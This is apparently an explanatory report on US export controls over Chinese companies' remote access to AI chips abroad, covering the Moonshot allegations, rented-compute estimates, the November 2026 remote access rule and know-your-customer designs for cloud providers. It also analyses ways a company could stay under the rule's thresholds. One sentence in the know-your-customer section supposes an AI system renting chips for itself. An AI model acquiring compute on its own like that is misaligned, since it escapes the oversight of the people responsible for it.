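### Kimi K3 and the BIS review of August 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, with benchmark scores close to those of the best American models. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of training on banned chips. He claimed that Moonshot had "acquired" Blackwell servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers.

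Whether Moonshot broke the chip rules depends on who owned the servers, which the word "acquired" leaves unclear. If Moonshot bought them through a Thai intermediary, someone needed a license. If a Thai company owned them and Moonshot logged in from China, this was a rental of the kind ByteDance and Tencent used, and probably legal. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used the chips remotely, which fits either version, but he did not name the Thai party. Moonshot had not responded about a week later (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). China's Commerce Ministry did respond, but with a denial of the distillation charge, in a statement introduced by CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

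In July, Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that a BIS spokesperson had confirmed a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced US chips. By August 7, the bureau's enforcement arm was also drawing up two lists of countries. One covers places with black markets that move chips into China, and the other covers places where Chinese companies use chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second list was unusual work for enforcement officers because they had no violation to enforce against. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, but it reversed course in November.

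### The totals

King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) and ChinaTalk both estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's work on smuggling and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, deal with chips that physically entered China. Readers often compare these figures, so the table puts them side by side.

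| Source | What the figure covers | Amount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely | 1.03 million H100-equivalents (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Reports and tender documents on individual clusters, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| King, lower bound | Rentals known from public reports | 670,000 H100-equivalents | Press reports |
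| King, upper bound | All capacity on the rental market, whoever uses it | 9 million H100-equivalents | Chip sales and company accounts |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Indictments and reporting on the black market |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Trade statistics and private supply-chain data |

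ChinaTalk's analyst gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, drew values from those ranges at random many times, and took the median of the resulting totals. The biggest uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The analyst also multiplied the total by a guessed factor to account for undiscovered rentals.

The Aolani, Datasection and INF Tech chips together come to only about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of ChinaTalk's median estimate, even if Tencent uses all of Datasection's chips and Aolani's whole cluster is built. Adding Apex's systems, again assuming 72-chip racks, raises the share to about 30%. The rest of the estimate depends on clusters with less public information and on the multiplier.

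King's upper bound is 9 million H100-equivalents, which Chinese companies would reach only by renting every available chip in the world. King starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China or to companies with no cloud business leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity reserved for American frontier laboratories leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers the total to 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but both draw on much the same reporting, so the agreement adds little confidence.

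ChinaTalk tried a more independent check. Its rental figure is part of an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for all the compute available to China, and a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Adding up that work gives a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, which the article divides by 20%, the share of the national fleet it assumes is working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The match could easily be luck, as the article admits, and it does not directly show how much of the total is rented.

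Nanos and colleagues base the SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts on customs records, and it is not an estimate of rented capacity. China lists servers by the country that made them, while Taiwan lists them by the country it shipped them to. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, which suggests that many servers reach China through other countries. Nanos and colleagues state that the trade figures exclude chips that Malaysian companies own and rent out remotely.

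Even as a measure of smuggling, the trade data has gaps. The customs category includes ordinary servers, and Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers held AI chips because the average price was $350,000 to $450,000. Price alone does not show that chips were smuggled, especially in 2026, when the US government had approved some Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds a similar but smaller discrepancy for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

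The CNN report quotes the short seller Culper Research, which attributes about 20% of Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese end users, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. This figure is even harder to use because it seems to combine smuggling with rental, and because a short seller makes money if Nvidia's share price falls.

A reasonable working estimate is that Chinese companies have rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, though the true figure could quite possibly be half or twice that.

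### Did rental help or harm US aims?

Critics of rental argue that it let Chinese laboratories train models they could not have trained at home, and the hardware figures give this some support. ChinaTalk counted about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips in China, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of domestic chips, so rented capacity was larger than any of these sources. Epoch AI concludes from a study of 1,604 Chinese AI job postings that Chinese laboratories often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips to pre-train large models. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. If domestic chips are excluded for that reason, rental supplied slightly more than half of the remaining capacity.

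Rented chips seem useful for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk itself doubts this because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. In a training run, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and it matters little if status reports reach an engineer in Beijing a fraction of a second late. Latency would matter if a company tried to join clusters in several countries into one run. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than latency.

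The evidence does not establish that the laboratories needed rented chips to train their models. They also had legal and smuggled Nvidia chips in China, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how they would have allocated those chips if they had been unable to rent. Some rented chips are also used to run models for users rather than to train them.

Defenders of rental argue that it kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology and that Washington could end the arrangement. Nvidia makes a commercial argument, saying in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* that winning the business of foreign clouds is "critical to maintain American technology leadership." Tan argues on strategic grounds that the United States can hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve but use it only once, and that using it early would push Beijing to build up its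 own chip industry faster. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Data centers in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, although Chinese suppliers had few to spare for export.

Defenders also argue that American intelligence agencies can learn about Chinese AI from how Chinese companies use the cloud. This works best when the provider is American, because US surveillance law can compel it to hand over information on foreign customers. The argument applies much less to Aolani or Datasection, and Chinese companies seem to have chosen third countries partly for this reason.

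Chinese companies did depend on rented American chips, but that dependence gave limited leverage. Cutting off a tenant stops its next training run and any service running on the rented chips, but the tenant keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. Beijing was also pressing its companies to buy domestic chips while they could still rent American ones, so open rental had not persuaded it to accept dependence. Each year of open access gave Chinese laboratories more finished models that a later cutoff could not take back, which is a good reason to doubt that waiting would have made the threat of a cutoff more valuable.

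## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 require, and what does it leave out?

Open access to rented American chips formally ended on November 19, 2026, when a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, took effect. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS issued the section in an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027.

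Under the rule, a sale of chips to a Japanese company can now need a license because of who will rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies with a Chinese parent already needed a license to buy the same chips anywhere in the world. BIS still regulates the export, reexport or in-country transfer of a chip, and a tenant who logs in does none of these. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, is therefore not quite right to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

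### The conditions for a license

The rule covers chips and computers under two entries on the Commerce Control List, 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. Entry 3A090 includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, and some slower chips with high performance for their area. Entry 4A090 covers the servers and boards that contain these chips. The rule also applies to products that contain an advanced chip but that BIS lists under other entries, for example because they encrypt data. It does not apply to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, as a separate product.

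Foreign-made goods normally fall outside the EAR if American content makes up a small part of their value, usually 25% or less. Exporters cannot use this exemption, known as *de minimis*, here. An American chip stays under the rule after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, however little of the server's value it represents.

The sender must also have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center of this kind. As in the older weapons rule, it is enough to be aware of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately fails to look. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. An exporter who does this properly and finds nothing has a good defense, even if a Chinese tenant turns up later.

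The rule concerns customers that the headquarters test assigns to Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's wording covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" such a company. The word "indirect" covers access through resellers. "For" seems to cover a contractor who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf without giving the company a password.

In the invented case from the first section, the rule covers the Singapore subsidiary as a customer because its parent is Chinese, even with a reseller in between. Whether the Malaysian operator needs a license then depends on the amount of computing power and on what the operator knows or has avoided finding out. The same rule also added destination controls for five countries, including Malaysia, so any new shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia now needs a license unless the recipient is American-owned. Section 744.24 therefore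 adds to those controls mainly in places such as Japan, which is not one of the five, and for chips that reached Malaysia before the rule took effect.

BIS will review applications case by case, so a license for a data center with Chinese tenants is possible.

The rule exempts only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social network plays next. BIS reasons that they "do not pose the same national security threat." The exception helps ByteDance, whose TikTok business depends on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because chips used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day. An operator that wants to rely on the exception needs some way to know what its tenant is running, but cloud providers ordinarily avoid looking inside their customers' jobs.

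### Twelve million TPP in chips

The license requirement starts above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. With the TPP of 15,832 worked out earlier for an H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Nvidia sells its newer chips in complete racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 40,000 per chip and 2.88 million per rack. The threshold is therefore about 4.2 racks, so a data center could serve Chinese customers from four racks without a license, but not from five.

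This number is low by the standards of the trade. The table compares it with the invented case and with the deals described in the last section, counting each Blackwell chip at 40,000.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 4,000 H100s | 63 million | 5 |
| INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 8 |
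| Datasection's whole fleet | 15,000 Blackwell chips | 600 million | 50 |
| Aolani's plan for ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 1.44 billion | 120 |

Even INF Tech, a start-up that Tan cited as a customer too small to worry about, is well above the rule's threshold. All the rentals to Chinese companies that were reported in the news before November 2026 would probably need a license today, unless they qualify for the recommender exception.

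### What counts toward the threshold

The count includes only the part of a data center's capacity that serves Chinese companies. An operator with 1,000 H100s is therefore above the threshold if it rents them all to a Chinese laboratory, while an operator with 100,000 stays below it if it rents only 500 to a Chinese bank.

Once a data center is above the threshold, though, the license requirement may apply even to chips that no Chinese customer will use. The preamble, BIS's explanation at the front of the rule, describes a control on chips going to such a data center. Read literally, it would cover a shipment for a Brazilian tenant in the same building. This would explain why Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

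The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" as well as within a single one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them pool hardware, share workloads, replicate data and so work as one. Without this provision, an operator could put three racks in each of ten connected buildings and claim to have ten small data centers. The definition also covers ordinary cloud design, since large providers connect neighboring sites so that customers can treat them as one. It is less clear whether two sites count as linked if they share workloads but do not replicate data, or if they belong to different companies.

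It is also unclear whether BIS counts Chinese customers separately or together. The preamble refers in one place to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters and in another to significant volumes for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at the same site and BIS counts them separately, each has an aggregate TPP of 1.6 million and nobody needs a license. If BIS counts them together, the total is 15.8 million and the operator is over the limit. Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural, which suggests the stricter reading, and a cautious operator will assume it.

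Shared hardware raises a similar problem. TPP measures hardware's speed, not how long it is used, but cloud customers often pay for hours on whichever machines are free. A Chinese company might use 1,500 H100s for 12 hours a day, with a Korean company using them at night. The Chinese company's peak capacity would be about twice the threshold, and its average capacity just under it. Counting the peak would be closer to the idea of installed capacity, but an operator could then exceed the limit through one afternoon of heavy use.

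The recommender exception makes the count even harder. If a tenant uses 2,000 H100s, 1,500 of them for recommendations, it would be natural to count only the other 500. That would keep the data center under the threshold as long as the tenant never moved a training job onto the machines used for recommendations.

Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and how aggregation works. BIS could answer several of these questions with a few worked examples.

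### Chips that are already in the data center

BIS extended the rule beyond shipments to later changes of use, because a rule about shipments alone would do little about the chips already in Malaysia, Japan and elsewhere. If a data center begins to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the "transfer" must get a license, even if they had no part in the original export.

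The legal argument rests on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. If renting chips to a Korean hospital is one use and renting them to a Chinese AI laboratory is another, then signing the laboratory as a customer counts as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. An operator could answer that the use has always been the same, renting the chips out, and that BIS has never withdrawn its 2009 opinion that a tenant receives no commodity. This answer seems at least defensible, and the Remote Access Security Act would avoid this kind of dispute.

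Under § 744.24(b)(3), operators that already had large Chinese customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue the service. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." Under this wording, an operator that keeps the tenant without a license may have trouble buying chips later, but is not threatened with a fine.

Losing a supplier hurts an operator more if it plans to expand. Aolani planned a cluster much larger than the hardware it already had, so it needed to keep its supplier. A company that has filled its building and expects to rent out the same chips for five years has less to lose, though it will still need spare parts and will eventually want newer models. BIS can also put an operator that defies it on its blacklist, the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect.

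The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If such a project was unlawful from the start, BIS could pursue the companies that supplied it, but if it was lawful, the 90 days are a deadline for ending a legitimate business.

Most of the evidence favors the operators. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from Wiley, states that US export controls did not bar such remote access before this rule, and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 and its guidance of May 2026 support the same conclusion. BIS's warning of May 2025 to suppliers of foreign cloud providers concerned only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so it would be difficult to apply to an ordinary commercial tenant.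 A project in which the Chinese customer secretly owned the chips would be different, because the headquarters test has covered such purchases since 2023.

### A BIS rule from outside BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

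The authorship doesn't change the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it through the usual procedure. It may matter in practice, because BIS staff have to answer exporters' questions, decide applications and bring cases under a text written outside the bureau. Exporters tend to ask about ambiguities like those in the threshold. The sentence in the press release also reads as if the bureau wanted to distance itself from the rule, though this is a guess.

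*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned the week before and was back in the job by early December. The scandal may well explain why the rule appeared in November, but it cannot explain the whole policy. Since the summer, BIS had been listing countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, and Congress had been working on the subject for two years. Wiley's alert calls the rule "long-awaited".

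### What a Chinese company can still do

A Chinese company can rent computing power up to the threshold. In its statement of purpose, BIS says the rule targets computing power suited to training or running advanced models, not smaller customers. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 757 H100s run 8-bit operations at 40% of their peak, they need more than five years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. A customer just below the threshold cannot train a frontier model of 2026, but it could train a model to match a leading open model of two years earlier, fine-tune a larger one, or serve a finished model to many users.

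A company that wants more could rent just under the threshold at several unlinked sites. This scales poorly, because replacing the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had rented abroad would take more than 1,300 sites, each with its own contract. But ten sites are feasible and would provide about 7,500 H100s for work that divides easily, such as running small experiments, generating training data or answering users' questions.

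The rule's provision on linked data centers is meant to counter this tactic, and it should work when one operator connects its own buildings. It works less well if the sites belong to ten operators and the customer's own software coordinates them. Each operator would see only a customer renting a modest amount of computing power, and none would have the knowledge that the rule requires. Training a single model this way would be slow because the sites would have to exchange updates over ordinary long-distance connections, but researchers have developed methods that need fewer exchanges.

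Some chips fall outside the rule. Nvidia gave the slowed-down H20 a TPP of just under 2,400 to keep it below the thresholds in entry 3A090. If Semafor was right that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on H20s in Southeast Asia, § 744.24 may not apply to those clusters. BIS could add such chips to the control list, as it has done with earlier designs.

Chips made without any US technology would also fall outside the remote access rule, but hardly any chips this powerful qualify, because nearly every advanced plant uses American equipment, which brings its chips under the foreign direct product rule. In May 2025 BIS went further with Huawei's Ascend chips, warning that their manufacture had probably broken US rules and that anyone who used them, in any country, risked a violation. A Malaysian operator that filled a data center with Ascends would therefore still face legal risk. Enforcement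 would be harder than with Nvidia chips, because BIS could not threaten to stop the supply. For now, China's own shortage of Ascends limits their use abroad more than US law does.

The headquarters test leaves another gap. If a founder from Shanghai registers a company in Singapore, keeps its headquarters there and owns it personally, the company has no Chinese parent under the rule. BIS tells exporters and data centers to check for ownership and control by persons in D:5 countries as well as for headquarters, but it is less clear what they should do when they find a Chinese owner and no Chinese headquarters. This might be a sign that the tenant is a front for someone else, in which case the words "indirect" and "for" apply. If the tenant is independent, the license requirement does not seem to cover it, and BIS would have to name the company individually on the Entity List.

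The largest omission is probably the United States itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers on American soil and use them from abroad. An export rule cannot cover chips that never leave the country, so the Select Committee on the CCP was too generous when it announced the rule as closing a loophole. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap, among others. The gap has an advantage for the US government, which can more easily monitor computing on its own soil, and for the same reason it is hard to believe that a Chinese laboratory would do its most important work there.

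Finally, a company that cannot rent chips may still buy access to a finished model. The rule concerns "computing power", which most naturally means capacity on which customers run their own programs. Few companies selling chatbot access are likely to read it more broadly unless BIS suggests they should, though one could argue that a provider answering millions of queries from a Chinese company is using computing power "for" that company. The new rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which removes the only entry on the control list written for the weights of AI models, though BIS had never enforced those controls. If Moonshot really did distill Anthropic's Fable, access to finished models matters for training too. A limit on chips would have made that distillation more expensive without preventing it.

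### First effects

Private companies began to restrict chip rentals to Chinese firms before the US government did. On November 7, Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes a slightly different rule, in which Nvidia would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. A provider that rents 40% of its chips to Chinese customers at double the usual price would get 57% of its revenue from China, so it would fail the revenue test but pass the chip test.

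Nvidia's limit is a share, whereas the threshold in § 744.24 is an amount. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit while exceeding the government's threshold 65 times over. A provider with 700 H100s and only Chinese tenants would exceed Nvidia's limit but stay below the government's threshold.

After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips went much further than it requires. They told neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. CNBC reported this based on two people familiar with the matter, and Stan summarizes the report. This private ban covers customers below 12 million TPP, whom the rule deliberately leaves alone, and customers for whom BIS might have granted a license. It makes sense for sellers because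 a small Chinese tenant brings in little money and a good deal of legal risk, and refusing outright is easier than working out who counts toward the threshold. The gap below the threshold is therefore narrower in practice than in law for as long as sellers stay nervous. But they can drop the condition whenever they like, and a customer they turn away cannot apply for a license to get around the refusal.

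Supplies to Southeast Asia also slowed. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. A temporary exemption gives shipments that were in transit when the rule took effect until December 21, 2026, to arrive, subject to conditions.

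According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. That is about five times the planned cost of Aolani's ByteDance cluster. The reaction was large, but § 744.24 did not cause all of it. The new license requirement for shipments to the five countries applies even to projects with no Chinese tenants, unless the owner is American, and banks and suppliers made cautious by the Nvidia scandal would have held up some deals anyway. Delayed projects may also go ahead later with different customers.

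This already seems to be happening. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants, and Asian operators are courting American customers. Stan reports that rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7% in a month. If a large group of customers really has left the market, that drop is modest, which suggests that other buyers are taking up much of the capacity.

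Chinese laboratories will have to rearrange their work, and SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would reverse the pattern Epoch AI found in Chinese job postings, where domestic chips mostly ran finished models and rarely pre-trained large ones. The rule gives laboratories a reason to switch because training a large model needs one big cluster, which the threshold catches, while serving users can be spread over many small sites. Section 744.24 covers running models as well as training them, so large foreign sites for running them would still need a license.

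China has threatened countermeasures, and its 2025 restrictions on rare earths showed that it has effective ones available. The US government has not tried to avoid them by playing down the rule's purpose. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told CNBC that Commerce had acted "to close off indirect access."

Host governments face two pressures. Their data center industries lose Chinese customers and, for now, some of their chip deliveries. BIS has also announced that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. A Malaysian official who would prefer not to inspect private data centers for Washington now has to weigh that preference against Malaysia's trade with the United States. BIS has not explained what a government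 must do to avoid this charge, which leaves the agency free to decide case by case.

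## What must a cloud provider find out about its customers?

An operator cannot tell whether it needs a license under the remote access rule until it knows who its customers are and who owns them. Banks have had to find out the same things about their clients for decades, and proposals for checking cloud customers borrow heavily from banking.

### How banks check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) takes US banks' duties to check their customers as its model for cloud computing. A bank must identify each new customer and any beneficial owners behind it, rate the customer's risk, and examine high-risk customers more closely. It must also monitor the account for as long as it is open and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury,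 enforces these duties and analyzes the reports.

Banking also shows how such a system can fail. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones, a trick known as structuring.

Checks can also be more frequent than is useful. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make permanent an exemption that lets banks avoid collecting ownership information again each time an existing customer opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change because the repetition has "little value" and irritates customers. Cloud customers can open accounts far more often than bank customers do, so a rule for computing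 power would soon cause the same problem.

Cloud providers can adopt banks' identity and ownership checks without much difficulty, because a company that can afford thousands of chips has already given the same documents to its bank. Monitoring is harder to adapt, because a bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, while a cloud provider sees how much computing a customer buys but usually not what the customer computes.

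Banks also get more help from abroad. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards for customer checks and publishes a list of countries that fall short. A bank dealing with a foreign bank therefore has some idea how well the other bank knows its clients. A Malaysian operator that takes on a foreign reseller has nothing comparable.

### A design for computing power

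Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI when Egan and Heim published their design in 2023. They proposed that the US government set a threshold in total FLOP, at about the level used to train then-leading models such as GPT-4, and revise it regularly. Only a handful of customers would have faced checks at first. A customer buying more hours would have had to pass the checks before crossing the threshold.

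Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate FLOP from their own invoices. In the invented case, the invoice would show 8.64 million chip-hours on H100s, from which the provider could calculate the earlier figure of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the provider would have to assume the utilization and arithmetic precision, which the invoice doesn't show.

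Above the threshold, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and board members, the nationality of its beneficial owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs included strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than the best existing models needed. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a genuine legal entity, partly so that an AI system could not rent chips for itself.

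Their paper opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. It recommended restricting large rentals to companies on the Entity List and using the checks to learn more about everyone else. The November 2026 rule goes much further, since it applies to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

A developer can evade a threshold for total FLOP by pausing a training run, saving the unfinished model and resuming with another provider. If the subsidiary in the invented case spent 30 days with each of three providers, each provider would count only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Egan and Heim expected providers to catch customers who posed as several companies, and to share information with each other. They asked the government for guidance on how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law.

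### The US rule proposed in January 2024

The US government took up know-your-customer rules for cloud providers because hackers were renting American servers for attacks, then moving to new ones before investigators caught up. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure-as-a-service providers identify their foreign customers. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, trace the order's legal basis to a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, say that work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration because industry resisted.

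President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also called for rules on AI training and foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a single rule to carry out both this order and the earlier one.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, contains the full text of a proposal that would have required each American provider to run a written "customer identification program". Before opening an account, the provider would have had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rule would not have applied. Otherwise, the provider would have had toverify the customer's identity and collect names, addresses, contact details, the source of payment and the IP addresses the customer logged in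 from. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

A beneficial owner was an individual who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The identity checks applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. Checking every account makes sense for preventing hacking, which may need only one cheap server, but it would have covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's design.

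Foreign resellers had to run their own customer identification programs, and the American provider had to make sure they did. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Commerce Department had little direct power over foreign resellers, so it tried to regulate them through American companies.

A provider also had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report was due within 15 days and had to include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model weights. The proposal left the exact technical conditions for later. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's building, and the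 American company has to file the report.

Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or bar a particular foreign person, or customers from a particular country. The grounds had to involve malicious cyber activity, so training a powerful model was not enough. Providers would also have had at least 180 days to comply, and the 90-day training run in the invented case could have started and finished in that time.

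### What remains of the proposal

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the legal basis for the parts of the proposal that dealt most directly with AI. He left his own order, 13984, in place.

| Duty or power in the proposal | Executive order behind it | Basis after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreign customers and their owners | 13984 | Remains |
| Restrict or bar customers over malicious cyber activity | 13984 | Remains |
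| Make foreign resellers identify their customers | 14110 | Explicit instruction gone |
| Report foreign customers who train large models | 14110 | Gone |

The reseller duty might be partly restored under Executive Order 13984, which calls for procedures to verify "any foreign persons acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", since a reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee. The order has no similar wording to support the reporting duty, although the government could look for authority elsewhere.

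The proposal is not yet binding. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as "processing consultation", the stage it reached when comments closed on April 29, 2024. A final rule could face a legal challenge. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law also used for US sanctions, and Allison and Triolo note that some legal scholars worry about its overuse.

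### The duties that do bind

Binding duties come from export law instead. One set applies to sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse these exports, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, provides for case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, the exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access by users such as military bodies, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List.

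The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places. A Chinese cloud provider that wanted H200s for its ordinary business would presumably have to list nearly all the customers it expected to serve with them. BIS expected about 100 extra license applications a year and estimated that the application forms would add 28.3 hours of work in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems far too low if the exporter has to collect a cloud provider's customer list.

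If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter also has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will give the weights of models trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. This requirement is unusual because it covers models as well as chips. But the exporter relies on what the buyer tells it.

Outside those sales, the main pressure on providers comes from the "knowledge" standard. Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that the US government already expected companies under its export controls and sanctions to know their customers and how those customers would use a product. This expectation had little force for cloud providers until the remote access rule, because renting had been exempt.

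In effect, operators have to do much of what a bank does. An operator needs to identify each large tenant, find out who owns it, and keep checking, because a tenant can expand past the licensing threshold or come under a Chinese parent company after signing. Good records help the operator show that it did not ignore warning signs. Reporting suspicions is the part of banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties that the knowledge standard does not impose by itself.

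A KYC statute would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator could penalize a provider just for having no file on a customer. Under the knowledge standard, BIS has to prove what the provider knew or avoided learning.

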